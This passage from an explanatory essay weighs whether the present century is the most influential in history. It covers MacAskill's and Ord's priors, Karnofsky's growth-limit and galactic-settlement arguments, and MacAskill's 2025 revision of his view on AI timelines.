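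| Starting assumption | Chance before the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, all of civilisation's history | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| MacAskill, its first tenth | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Ord, counting centuries | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| Ord, counting people | 5% | 84% |

People who agree about the evidence can therefore put the chance that our time is the exceptional one at 0.01% or at 84%. Someone who gives 90% weight to MacAskill's one in 100,000 and 10% to Ord's one in 20 ends up at about 33%.

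The evidence may be weaker than this, because early Christians, the Protestant reformers and the generation that fought the Second World War could all have thought they lived at the hinge. If one ordinary century in ten looks like a hinge to the people in it, the factor is 10 and the figure in the bottom row falls to 34%.

MacAskill has good objections to Ord's method. Its result depends on whether one starts counting with the first humans, the first cities or the first computers. It also gives absurd results for other records, since the first person ever born would have had to assume a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord replies that he would use the method only for events that rule out later ones. He also argues that MacAskill's method sets the starting probability so low that human extinction this century would be almost impossible, simply because the method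 assumes that humanity has a long future.

Neither starting point deserves much confidence. But MacAskill agrees that earlier people should get more weight than later people, and the probabilities are tiny only if earlier people get almost no extra weight.

### Growth that has to stop

We can also judge whether our time is unusual by comparing it with other times. Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, does this with economic growth in his essay *This Can't Go On*. Adapting Hanson's argument that growth must eventually stop, he calculates that after 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. That would be several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy, which is more than 100,000 light-years across, too large for anyone to leave in that time.

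Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses the objection that growth doesn't have to use more matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a bad one. Even if matter is no obstacle, each of ten billion people would have to enjoy goods worth about 10^60 times everything the world now produces in a year, which is hard to believe.

Growth at today's pace must be temporary. The economy can grow this fast for at most about 80 more centuries, unless it shrinks in some centuries in between. Karnofsky concludes that ours is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, which would put it in the top 1% if humanity lasts a million years. He sees three ways for the present pace to end: growth could slow down, speed up until it reaches physical limits, or collapse.

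The calculation doesn't show which of these will happen or when. Growth could fade so gradually over a thousand years that nobody would notice a transition.

MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument that our time is unusually influential, because a civilisation that invents things quickly is more likely to come across a decisive technology. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, 10% is only 0.1% per century. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces influence.

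### Is every view of the future strange?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says he thinks AI could enable humanity or its digital descendants to start settling the galaxy this century. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, but argues that the alternatives are strange too.

If settlement instead begins in 100,000 years, after many civilisations have risen and fallen, the delay would be less than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history, which covers more than 13 billion years. People alive today would still be among the first of an enormous number, at the start of the relatively short period in which an almost lifeless galaxy fills up.

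The remaining view is that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of the ways this could happen above 50%. But he thinks ruling out settlement would take extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology, about what people will choose for thousands of years, or about extinction.

Karnofsky is right that such certainty would be unreasonable, but the outcome itself, a species living on one planet and then dying out, might be ordinary. Our era is special only on views that give galactic settlement a real chance, and he supports that chance mainly by noting that settlement seems physically possible and that the galaxy looks empty.

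*The most important century is not unlikely* notes that people often first respond to the claim that our time is exceptional by asking "What are the chances?" If a galactic civilisation arises, a random human should expect to live billions of years from now, so it would be surprising to find ourselves living this early. As in the doomsday argument, this is a reason to doubt that the civilisation will arise, not that its founders would matter. Anyone who still expects a galactic future has already accepted that we are extraordinarily early.

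Living early in human history doesn't make this century exceptional, because later generations might have much the same chance to influence everyone who follows. MacAskill thinks people may stay mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the solar system could exchange messages within hours.

### Three ways to be exceptional

People who say we live at a special time may mean that change is faster than at any other time, that people now have more influence over the future than anyone else will, or that this is the last stage before lasting improvement. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

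The evidence for fast change is good. Karnofsky notes that 553 of the 654 pages in Isaac Asimov's history of science and discovery cover the years after 1500, although the history begins four million years ago. Such books may favour the recent past, but economic growth shows a similar pattern. His limit on growth makes it likely that our era will remain one of the fastest-changing, though a later century could still be faster. Hanson's growth modes, for example, allow several more accelerations.

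Fast change doesn't always give people influence, because they may be unable to steer it. People can also be influential when change is slow. MacAskill's list of candidates includes the founders of the world religions and the framers of the American constitution, and John Adams expected America's new institutions to last for thousands of years. The arguments of MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord are about influence, but they don't settle whether this century is the most influential. Karnofsky's arguments about growth and the galaxy make it more plausible that the next few thousand years as a whole will be highly influential.

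None of these arguments gives a reason to expect lasting improvement, which the transition claim requires. The doomsday argument counts against such improvement, since it can't last long if few people are still to come. Great influence also fits badly with the comforting comparison to childhood, which suggests that humanity will grow up well. We can be highly influential only if the future could still turn out badly, as it could in a time of perils.

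### Has MacAskill changed his mind?

In a 2019 post, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century between 0.1% and 1%. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had "really changed" his view of when human-level AI might arrive, and that he took seriously the idea that it could come within three to five years.

He said he used to rely on the stability of broad trends and on how unlikely it is to live at a crucial moment. He had since informally compared this approach with reasoning about the underlying mechanisms, and thought the second had done better on the COVID pandemic, the price and spread of solar power, and progress in AI. He also pointed out that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress. He acknowledged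 that many of the best forecasters disagree with him.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025), MacAskill writes that he now expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI taking control. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in, so people can affect the long-run future in ways other than preventing a catastrophe.

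This is a large change. If a third of the uncertainty about a future that could last millions of years is settled in one century, that century is far more important than an average one. But it isn't quite a reversal, because two-thirds would remain. The new figure also measures how much gets decided this century, whereas his definition of influence measures how much good one person's resources can do, and a great deal could be decided in a century when most people have little say in it.

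MacAskill's change of mind also casts doubt on his earlier starting probabilities. A few successful forecasts can't make a claim ten million times as likely, so anyone persuaded by them must have started from a probability much higher than one in 100 million.
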